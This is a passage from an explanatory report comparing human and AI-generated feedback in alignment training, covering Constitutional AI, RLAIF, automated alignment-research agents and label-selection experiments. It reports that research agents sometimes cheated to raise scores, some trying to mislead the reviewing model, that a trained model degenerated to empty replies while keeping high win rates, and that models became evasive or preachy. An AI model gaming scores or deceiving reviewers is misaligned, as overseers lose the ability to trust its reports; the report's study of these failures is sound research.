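In the second stage, a model replaced the human labelers for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each hostile prompt, and a separate feedback model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better under a given principle. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for the two options became the label, so a slight preference could be recorded as 60–40 instead of 100–0. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of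 helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers judged the model trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at similar levels of helpfulness. The comparison was not quite fair to the second model, because its labels predated the standard used in the test. Anthropic had collected them by asking workers only which reply was more harmful, and the workers' choices taught the model to be evasive. For the new test, Anthropic told workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question.

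That mismatch illustrates an advantage of AI feedback that the price per label doesn't reflect. When a developer changes its mind about what it wants, old human labels lose much of their value. Replacing 182,831 of them at a dollar each would cost about $183,000, whereas a feedback model needs only new principles and another run. Bai and colleagues used this advantage when their model, after too much training, began to lecture people and add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". AI labels do not prevent such overoptimization, but rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

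People still supplied a good deal of data. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335 by imitating them. The original assistant was also trained on human labels to follow instructions, which it had to be able to do before it could criticize or revise anything.

### The same win rate for a tenth of the price

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested AI labels against human labels of the same answers, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The Google team used the largest version of the company's PaLM 2 model to relabel comparisons that people had already labeled, taken from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a small version of PaLM 2,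 and asked people to evaluate the results.

| Task | What people measured | Human labels | AI labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Wins against the starting model | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful conversation | Wins against the starting model | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless conversation | Share of harmless replies | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

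In direct comparisons of the two trained models, people had no significant preference on summaries or helpfulness. Both models beat the starting model on summaries partly because they wrote longer ones. After correcting for length, the win rates against it were 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels. The gap on harmlessness is harder to interpret, because raters marked each reply only as harmful or harmless, and a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

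Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure is GPT-4's price for two readings of about 830 tokens each and a short written rationale, and the human figure is Google's annotation rate for about 300 words. At these prices, labeling all 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate is rough because it uses GPT-4's price although PaLM 2 did the labeling, and because it leaves out the cost of training annotators. The gap has since widened, and at the 2026 prices Lambert gives, a human label costs more than a hundred times as much as an AI label.

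An AI label costs an eleventh as much as a human label, so it is the better buy if it adds more than an eleventh as much. Whether it does depends on the measure. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels was 5.1 points worse at predicting human choices than the one trained on human labels. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues found, that gap equals four to five doublings of human labels, so a twenty-fifth of the human labels might have produced an equally accurate reward model for less money. However, the final language model did as well with AI labels as with the full human set. The final model's performance is closer to what a developer wants. Reward model accuracy also favours human labels, because the test choices came from the same pool of people as the training labels.

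Using more compute for the labeler improved the labels. The largest PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78.0% of the summaries, a medium version on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. The small models' choices depended partly on the order of the summaries. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the smallest version picked the same position again 56% of the time, against 18% for the largest. They averaged the results from both orders to cancel this bias, so each label required running the model twice.

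Lee and colleagues measured their 78% agreement only on pairs where a person had strongly preferred one summary. Such pairs are easier to judge, so the 78% looks better than it is when compared with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues estimated for people.

Another experiment removed the reward model and had a small PaLM 2 model score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. For summaries, people preferred the results 60% of the time over those of the usual method with a labeler of the same size. For helpful conversation, the same model served as both judge and starting point, and the trained version won 66% of comparisons against the original. AI feedback can therefore improve a model even when the judge is no stronger, presumably because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

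### Training on written specifications

Developers now use AI feedback for much more than comparisons. Lambert describes its spread to evaluation and to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the result.

In Constitutional AI, the trained model learned from revised answers and reward scores but not from the principles themselves. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, teaches the model the text of its safety policies. OpenAI first puts the relevant policy in the prompt and has a model reason about a request. A judge model that also has the policy filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy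 without being shown it. During reinforcement learning, the judge then scores new answers against the same policy. People write the policy but not the example reasoning or answers.

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave in general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The revision also added guidance on how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to infer what people want.

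Writing such a document is easier than getting a model to follow it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec, and it is exploring new training methods. The quality of the writing also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples do not teach a model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations already settle the answer. Such examples add about as little as a comparison in which one answer is obviously better.

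### AI agents that do the research

Developers have begun to use compute for the research behind alignment training, as well as for the labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and five agents worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and read the score. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

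Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' top method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, and that the fixes carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 researchers with AI safety experience also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%.

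The contest favoured the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts and probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of the value of human ideas, they started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea. Those runs did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

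Attempts are cheap enough that agents don't need good first guesses. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they train on. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

The fixes may have carried an alignment tax that the study was too small to measure. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the researchers' check on general ability because, with 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

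Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and the best set had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. The retrained model scored 65% on simulated audits, in which another model invents situations meant to bring out bad behaviour, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. By contrast, Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot in 2023. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some training on alignment data, so the 2,400 examples don't account for its whole score. Sonnet 5 also chose the examples by their effect on the same kind of audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

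### Where the human hours go

In these projects, people wrote fewer labels and more of the material that controls how a model labels. The second stage of Constitutional AI had its own list of 16 principles, each governing about 11,400 comparisons. A badly worded principle can therefore spoil thousands of labels, compared with the one a crowdworker spoils by misreading a conversation. A hundred hours of expert drafting at $150 an hour would have added eight cents to the cost of each label, so there was little reason to economise on drafting.

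A little human work on tests also has a large effect. Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses themselves. When agents optimized a single benchmark, their fix did not generalise, so the method depended heavily on the choice of several different ones. The agents have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has turned into a benchmark. OpenAI also kept people involved in its tests. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, on an earlier version of the Model Spec, describes prompts that models wrote and experts reviewed, along with a pilot study of more than 1,000 users.

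Auditing can take more human time as the agents produce more. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run generated a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The agents sometimes cheated to raise a score, and the researchers could not easily predict when. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent retrained the same model to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code.

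### When judge and pupil share errors

The reviewer in that study was also Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents. A second check is worth much less if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. If a judge and an independent reviewer each miss 10% of bad answers, both miss only 1%. If their mistakes have correlation ρ and each misses a share p, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

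With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, both miss 5.5% of bad answers, more than five times as many.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this correlation central to its case against handing alignment research to agents. A post summarising the argument attributes it to the agents' shared weights, training processes and data. The paper warns that the result could be a catastrophically misleading safety case (an argument from evidence that a system is safe), even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The post acknowledges that human researchers share biases too, so the comparison is between two flawed sources of judgment. The paper argues from how such research works and does not measure the correlation.

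Lee and colleagues' results show that extra compute does little to correct an error that a judge makes consistently. They had PaLM 2 write 16 rationales for each label and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how varied the rationales were. The researchers knew that the judge favoured answers in one position, so they could cancel that bias by swapping the answers. Swapping would not remove a shared blind spot about what counts as honest or harmful, and a developer would need judgments from outside the model family to find it.

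### Judging without an answer key

The agents that beat 28 researchers could use benchmarks to check which ideas worked. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge research ideas without benchmarks. They used Claude to write AI safety research proposals, had experienced researchers score them, and asked models which of two proposals the researchers had rated higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing.

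With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better when the two proposals addressed different research questions, picking the researchers' favourite in 69% of 74 pairs. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it picked the favourite in only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the gap arises because, when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how directly each one answers it.

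Good human labels were also hard to get. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and only strongly felt judgments were kept. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Labels like these take several experts' time, and the filtering removes most candidate pairs.

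A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model could not search the web, so both might do better with more time and better tools. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed. *TASTE* is still a reason for caution about AI feedback on alignment in the fuller sense. There is also no answer key for whether a model behaves well where nobody can check, and a reward built from such judgments would be mostly noise or bias.

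### Sending some comparisons to people

Simply pooling human and AI labels may be no better than using human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to the human labels for summaries, the resulting model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was within the margin of error.

Miranda and colleagues, in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), chose more carefully which comparisons humans and AI should label. They collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons and trained a model to predict how good a reward model any mixture of the two would produce. They then picked the mixture with the best prediction, which produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern, so sending people only the hardest cases would not have been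 the best rule. The Skywork project, in which humans checked a small share of the comparisons, divided the work similarly.

Another approach uses human labels to correct the AI ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats an AI label as a biased stand-in for a human one, and cites recent work that proves when a small amount of good human data is enough to recover human preferences. The basic idea is easiest to see for a single average, such as how often people prefer the more cautious of two answers. A model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the developer computes

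AI average on everything + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample

The second term removes the bias. If people split evenly, AI labels are plentiful, and disagreements go equally often in each direction, the variance of the corrected estimate with n human labels is (1 − a)/n, where a is the rate at which the AI agrees with people. Without AI labels, the variance is 0.25/n. At 90% agreement, each human label is therefore as informative as 2.5 would be without AI labels, and at 95% it is as informative as five. At 75% the AI labels add nothing, and below that they make the estimate worse unless the developer gives them less weight. Lee and colleagues' labeler reached 78.0% agreement on summaries, 72.1% on harmlessness and 69.1% on helpfulness, so in 2023 this simple correction would have helped only for summaries, and only slightly.

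The correction works only if the human sample is random. If a developer sends people only the comparisons on which the AI judge has low confidence, nobody checks its high-confidence errors, and those are the errors a model trained on its labels is most likely to learn.

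## Choosing which comparisons to label: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

A reward model learns little from a comparison whose outcome it already predicts correctly. Labeling the comparisons it is least certain about can make each label much more informative, though it leaves the model's confident errors unchecked. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined this way of choosing comparisons with constant retraining, and needed a tenth as many labels to match ordinary RLHF.

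### Four ways to use a label

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and used 200,000 training prompts. A reward model built from a larger Google model, Gemini, simulated the raters' choices, so the experiment needed no human labels. The researchers compared four methods by their win rates against a fixed baseline model.

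| Method | Pair that gets a label | Training schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two random answers from the starting model | Once, on all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Two random answers from the latest model | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Two of the current model's sixteen answers, at random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of sixteen answers on which predictions vary most | After every 64 labels |

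Updating every 64 labels means the comparisons are always between answers from the current model. With 20,000 labels, that makes 313 rounds, close to the limit of the round-based approach that Gao and colleagues' formula supported. The reward model also makes each label more useful, because for every labeled pair the language model trains on three unlabeled ones as well, with the reward model's predictions as the training signal for all four. Updating the language model without a reward model gave results somewhat better than offline RLHF but well short of the researchers' online method.

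Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, ε, to the training signal for each answer:

signal = P(this answer beats the other) − 0.5 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance of winning. Without the constant ε, the signals for the two answers are +0.3 and −0.3. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25, so training raises the better answer's probability a little more strongly than it lowers the worse one's. The paper's term for this constant is an "affirmative nudge". It probably helps because lowering a bad answer's probability does not determine which other answers become more likely, and some of those may be worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse, but both gave lower win rates.

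Exploration adds a way to measure uncertainty. The researchers attached an ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model, which together add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and for each pair every head predicts the chance that one answer beats the other. The algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

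An average prediction of 50% can mean two different things. If all the heads predict 50%, the variance is zero, and the reward model has learned that raters would be evenly split. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would help settle which half is right. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

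### Twenty thousand labels against two hundred thousand

Offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that exploration reached with 20,000. This measured difference does not isolate the effect of choosing pairs well, because exploration also used frequent updates and the nudge, which offline RLHF lacked.

Offline RLHF also doesn't represent current practice well. Anthropic was already collecting comparisons on successive versions of its assistant in 2022, and a developer that does the same would probably save less than nine-tenths of its labels. The periodic method is closer to that practice, but it makes its first update only after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still identical to offline RLHF.

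The paper's most striking number is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of exploration and another to those of offline RLHF, then extended both. On these curves, exploration with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion, a thousandfold saving. The curves have the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate and n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the curve gives a win rate of 50%, and b describes how quickly the model's losses shrink after that.

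The slope of the curve is the marginal value of a label:

dw/dn = 0.5b · a^b · n^(−b−1)

Since 0.5(n/a)^(−b) is the loss rate, 1 − w, this simplifies to

marginal value = b(1 − w)/n

Another label is therefore worth more if the model still loses often, and less if the developer already has many labels. Increasing the number of labels by 1% removes about b% of the remaining losses.

The measured and projected savings determine the ratio of b between the two methods. Increasing the labels for exploration 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, matches a 5,000-fold increase for offline RLHF, from 200,000 to a billion. Under the formula, b must therefore be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF (log 5,000 / log 50).

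The table below shows an example with assumed values. The two methods match at a 70% win rate, and b is 0.22 for exploration and 0.10 for offline RLHF.

| Method | Labels | Win rate | Marginal gain per 1,000 labels, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | 20,000 | 62.2% | 0.19 |
| Exploration | 20,000 | 70.0% | 0.33 |
| Offline RLHF | 200,000 | 70.0% | 0.015 |
| Exploration | 200,000 | 81.9% | 0.020 |

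At a win rate of 70%, another label is worth 22 times as much with exploration as without it. The ratio would be the same at any other assumed win rate, because it is the ratio of the two values of b multiplied by the tenfold difference in labels. When both methods have 200,000 labels, however, another label is worth only about 1.3 times as much with exploration, because most of the easy improvements from exploration have already been made.

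Better selection therefore does not always reduce the labeling budget. A developer aiming for a 70% win rate would buy a tenth as many labels, but one who keeps buying until the next label is no longer worth its price would buy more. In this example, that developer would buy about 250,000 labels for exploration, compared with 200,000 for offline RLHF.

The thousandfold projection deserves much less confidence than the tenfold result. It extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, and a small change in the fit makes a large difference. If b were 1.5 times as large for exploration instead of 2.2 times, a million labels would match about 70 million offline labels instead of a billion. The formula also lets the win rate approach 100%, which cannot happen if the baseline model already answers some prompts as well as possible. Collecting a billion labels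 on 200,000 prompts would also take 5,000 comparisons per prompt, many of them redundant.

### The price of choosing

Exploration uses more compute per label than offline RLHF. For each label, the current model writes 16 answers to the labeled prompt and 16 to another prompt that gets no label. The reward model scores all 32, then scores the first 16 again after learning from the new label. Offline RLHF needs about four answers per label, two for the comparison and two for training the language model.

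By a rough estimate, exploration uses about 4.8 seconds of chip time per label, which costs 0.4 cents. This assumes answers of 500 tokens and the same chip as the earlier estimates for reward models, at $3 an hour and 400 trillion operations per second. The chip runs at a quarter of that speed when generating text, and generating or scoring takes a third as many operations per token as training.

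If exploration needs one label where the ordinary method needs g, and its compute costs c per label, it saves money when the price of a label is above

c / (g − 1)

This break-even price is on the high side, because it counts none of the ordinary method's compute.

| Model and length of answers | Compute per label | Break-even price, tenfold saving | Break-even price, twofold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
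| 9 billion parameters, 500 tokens | $0.004 | $0.0004 | $0.004 |
| 900 billion parameters, 500 tokens | $0.40 | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| 900 billion parameters, 20,000 tokens | $16 | $1.80 | $16 |

Lambert puts the cost of a human label at a dollar or more, and at that price exploration is easily worth its compute cost in the first two rows. The last row is less clear, but a person would need about two hours to read two answers of that length, so the label would also cost far more than a dollar. AI labels cost less than a cent each, so they would not justify exploration with the larger model.

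For the 9-billion-parameter model, exploration probably uses less compute in total than offline RLHF, because it needs about seven times as much compute per label but only a tenth as many labels.

Leaving chips idle while people label costs more than the computation itself. If eight chips sit idle for half an hour in each of the 313 rounds, the waiting costs about $3,800, or 19 cents per label. This raises the break-even label price for a tenfold saving to about two cents, which is still low. Organising the work is harder. The vendor contract that Lambert describes delivers labels weekly for six weeks, which allows six updates instead of 313. A developer would need raters on call and would have less time to catch bad labels before the models learned from them.

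### Other tests of selection

The closest precedent is *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier DeepMind project that also used an ensemble to choose pairs and reached high performance with far fewer labels. It trained the reward model but left the language model unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar design, which stopped improving once the reward model had learned what it could about the fixed model's answers.

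Liu and colleagues' own method updated both models. On Reddit summaries, it needed only a fifth to a half as many labels as online training with unselected pairs to reach the same win rates. Because that baseline already updated the language model continuously, this two- to fivefold saving is a better guide to the value of selection than DeepMind's tenfold figure. Their raters were also simulated, and their models were smaller, with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

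They also compared rules for choosing pairs. The best results didn't come from picking the most uncertain pair, which is almost the same as DeepMind's rule. It worked better to start with an answer that was probably good and pair it with the one that made the outcome most uncertain. So DeepMind's rule may not be the best available.

Apart from DeepMind's, the largest reported saving comes from a simulation without a language model. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden values and tried to recover the values from noisy comparisons. Their best method borrowed from Swiss chess tournaments, which pair players with similar scores. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform what this method achieved with fewer than 2,500. But 100 items make only 4,950 pairs, so random pairing compared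 the same pairs repeatedly. A reward model has to judge answers that nobody has compared, so a saving in ranking a fixed list may not carry over.

Two 2026 studies are less favourable to selection by uncertainty. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated answers to each prompt with 30 open models, used different rules to choose a pair of answers, and had a large language model label each pair. They then used these pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

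| Selection rule | Average of four benchmarks, fine-tuned model | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse fine-tuned model than choosing pairs at random, while the difference for reward models was not significant. The uncertainty rule tended to select answers from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. The preferred answers in its pairs averaged 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random pairs, so the fine-tuned model often learned to imitate mediocre answers. Rules designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

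These results do not necessarily contradict DeepMind's. In DPO, the language model learns directly from the labeled pairs, so a pair has to be good training material as well as informative to label. Asghari and colleagues trained the reward model on uncertain pairs, but they trained the language model mostly on pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. Each model therefore got the kind of pair that suits it, though neither team tested this explanation directly.

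*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports little benefit even from choosing pairs with large gaps in predicted quality. The rule it tested selected the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then response pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Across models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle of labeling and training took 20 times as long. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, one model trained on random pairs beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons, while the same model trained on selected pairs did so in 66%.

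The source of the answers may explain why looking for gaps worked in one study and not the other. Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the answers differed greatly in quality. Performance fell substantially when they used only the 15 largest models. Oh and colleagues chose among one model's answers, which are more alike, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one. DeepMind's sixteen answers also came from one model, which makes the large saving in its experiment more surprising and a replication more valuable.

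No independent team appears to have published a replication. Asghari and colleagues state that they do not aim "to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results", so an outside team would have to fill in the missing settings. They also tested only one size of model, and label savings can change with size. Liu and colleagues found that a rival selection method saved many labels at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion, although their own method kept its advantage.

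### Simulated raters and real ones

Asghari and colleagues developed all four methods by trial and error. With simulated raters, each trial requires only compute. With human raters, a developer who needed ten attempts of 20,000 labels each to find good settings would have used the 200,000 labels that the method was supposed to replace. Settings that work for one model may work for the next, but the researchers did not test this.

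Human raters may also find the chosen pairs harder to compare. In another of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for the main reason behind a 1933 order restricting private gold holdings. The lowest-variance pair was two nearly identical sentences. In the highest-variance pair, both responses gave the same correct reason but supported it with several paragraphs of different reasoning. Those take much longer to compare, so raters paid by the hour would cost more per label. If the chosen pairs took twice as long to judge, needing a tenth as many labels would cut the labeling cost to a fifth.

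The simulated raters also share two weaknesses with Gao and colleagues' gold model. Their preferences are more consistent than people's, and they may be easier than people's for a Gemma reward model to predict because the raters are based on Gemini, a related model.

Automated raters can also give useless models high win rates. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a safety reward model's judgments gradually stopped answering. By the end it returned an empty reply to all 16 test prompts, yet its win rate stayed above 70%. Nothing suggests that DeepMind's model failed this way, since the paper prints sensible answers from it. But the model could have become less honest or less safe without lowering its win rates, if the simulated raters did not penalise the change.

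Exploration also worsens the shortage of labels on rare situations. It selects which answers to compare but not which prompts to use, and Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. A developer who stopped after labeling 20,000 of the 200,000 prompts would therefore get only about a tenth as many labels on users in a mental health crisis as a developer who labeled all of them.

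## Experiments that divide a fixed budget between data and compute

DeepMind's method makes each label more informative, but a developer still has to decide how much of a budget to spend on labels. The most direct way to decide is to fix the budget, train a model for each split, and compare the results. Researchers have tested splits between demonstrations and comparisons, between human and machine-made data, and among the uses of compute in reinforcement learning.

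### Demonstrations or comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, split budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples between demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and comparisons for DPO. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to summarise, hold helpful conversations, follow precise instructions and solve school maths problems.

Buying only demonstrations worked best for datasets of fewer than about 1,000 examples. Above that, the best mix shifted towards comparisons, often three for each demonstration. A poor division could waste most of a budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with one-quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with three-quarters demonstrations.

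Spending nothing on demonstrations also worked badly, especially in maths. An untuned model often answers a maths problem with a bare number, while the training examples show the steps. DPO penalises large departures from the starting model, so it teaches the new format poorly. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and improved maths results by 15% to 20%. Comparisons therefore help little until a few demonstrations have taught the format.

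These results are based on demonstrations and comparisons costing the same. With GPT-4o, writing a demonstration cost Raghavendra and colleagues about twice as much as judging a comparison, and they cite human prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. Under most of the price ratios they tried, it was still worthwhile to spend mainly on comparisons after some initial demonstrations.

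The exact split matters less than these results may suggest. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits gave a score within 10% of the best. A developer could also find a good split by testing five splits on only the smallest model in a family and taking the middle of the acceptable range. For larger models, that choice came within 5% of the best score in 94% of cases.

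However, a tolerance of 10% is generous. A model that could score 80 would be within it at 72, and two training methods often differ by less than 8 points.

Compute accounts for very little of the budget in either experiment. Raghavendra and colleagues rented a chip for $1.75 an hour and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, or roughly $0.0002 per example. The paper gives $0.00001, which does not follow from those figures. A human label costs thousands of times more, so in practice the choice was between two kinds of label. Compute would not be negligible for a much larger model or a long reinforcement learning run, and the estimate leaves out the cost of more than 1,000 experimental runs.

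### Human or machine-made data for the same money

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing human labels with compute by spending equal sums on human comparisons and on comparisons in which models wrote both answers and picked the better one. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a machine-made one at one or two cents. For helpful conversation, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 machine-made ones. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, followed by DPO.

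Machine-generated data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and further spending could make a model worse. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Human data did better than machine-made data only with much larger budgets. At $13,000, it slightly beat the best result from machine-made data on helpfulness for two of the three models. It never matched machine-made data on summaries. The table shows how one model, Qwen 2.5, did on summaries after training on human comparisons.

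| Spending | Human comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 41% |
| $300 | 230 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 28% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | 42% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | 53% |

The first few hundred dollars of human data had a negative marginal value for this model, possibly because training on so little data damaged a skill it already had. Gao and colleagues found a similar threshold in reward models, which learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At $1.30 each, 2,000 comparisons cost $2,600, which is more than any budget at which Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources directly.

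The comparison also favours machine-made data because an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning wrote the machine-made answers, and the budget did not include the cost of creating that model. The trained models learned to imitate these answers. Lee and colleagues had people and a model label the same answers, but here the answers differed too, so some of the advantage may come from better answers rather than cheaper judgments.

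The human data also varied in quality. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made every model worse, while training on data from annotators given explicit guidelines kept improving results as the budget grew.

Splitting the budget between human and machine-made comparisons did not help either. With $13,000 to spend on comparisons of summaries, a Llama model trained on mixed data had a win rate of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best machine-made set. But machine-made comparisons are so cheap that they outnumbered the human ones even when 98% of the money went to human data. Banerjee and colleagues also did not select which comparisons people would label, whereas Miranda and colleagues did so when their mixture beat either source alone.

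A language model judged the comparisons behind all these win rates. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. The tests did not measure honesty or safety.

### Where the compute goes

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate answers, to update the model and, when the reward comes from another model, to run that model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held total compute roughly fixed and tracked the update fraction:

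ρ = compute for updates / (compute for generation + updates + rewards)

The experiments used Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on maths problems. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the runs with the highest training reward had a ρ of about 0.72 when answers were graded by simple rules, and about 0.44 when they were graded by a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

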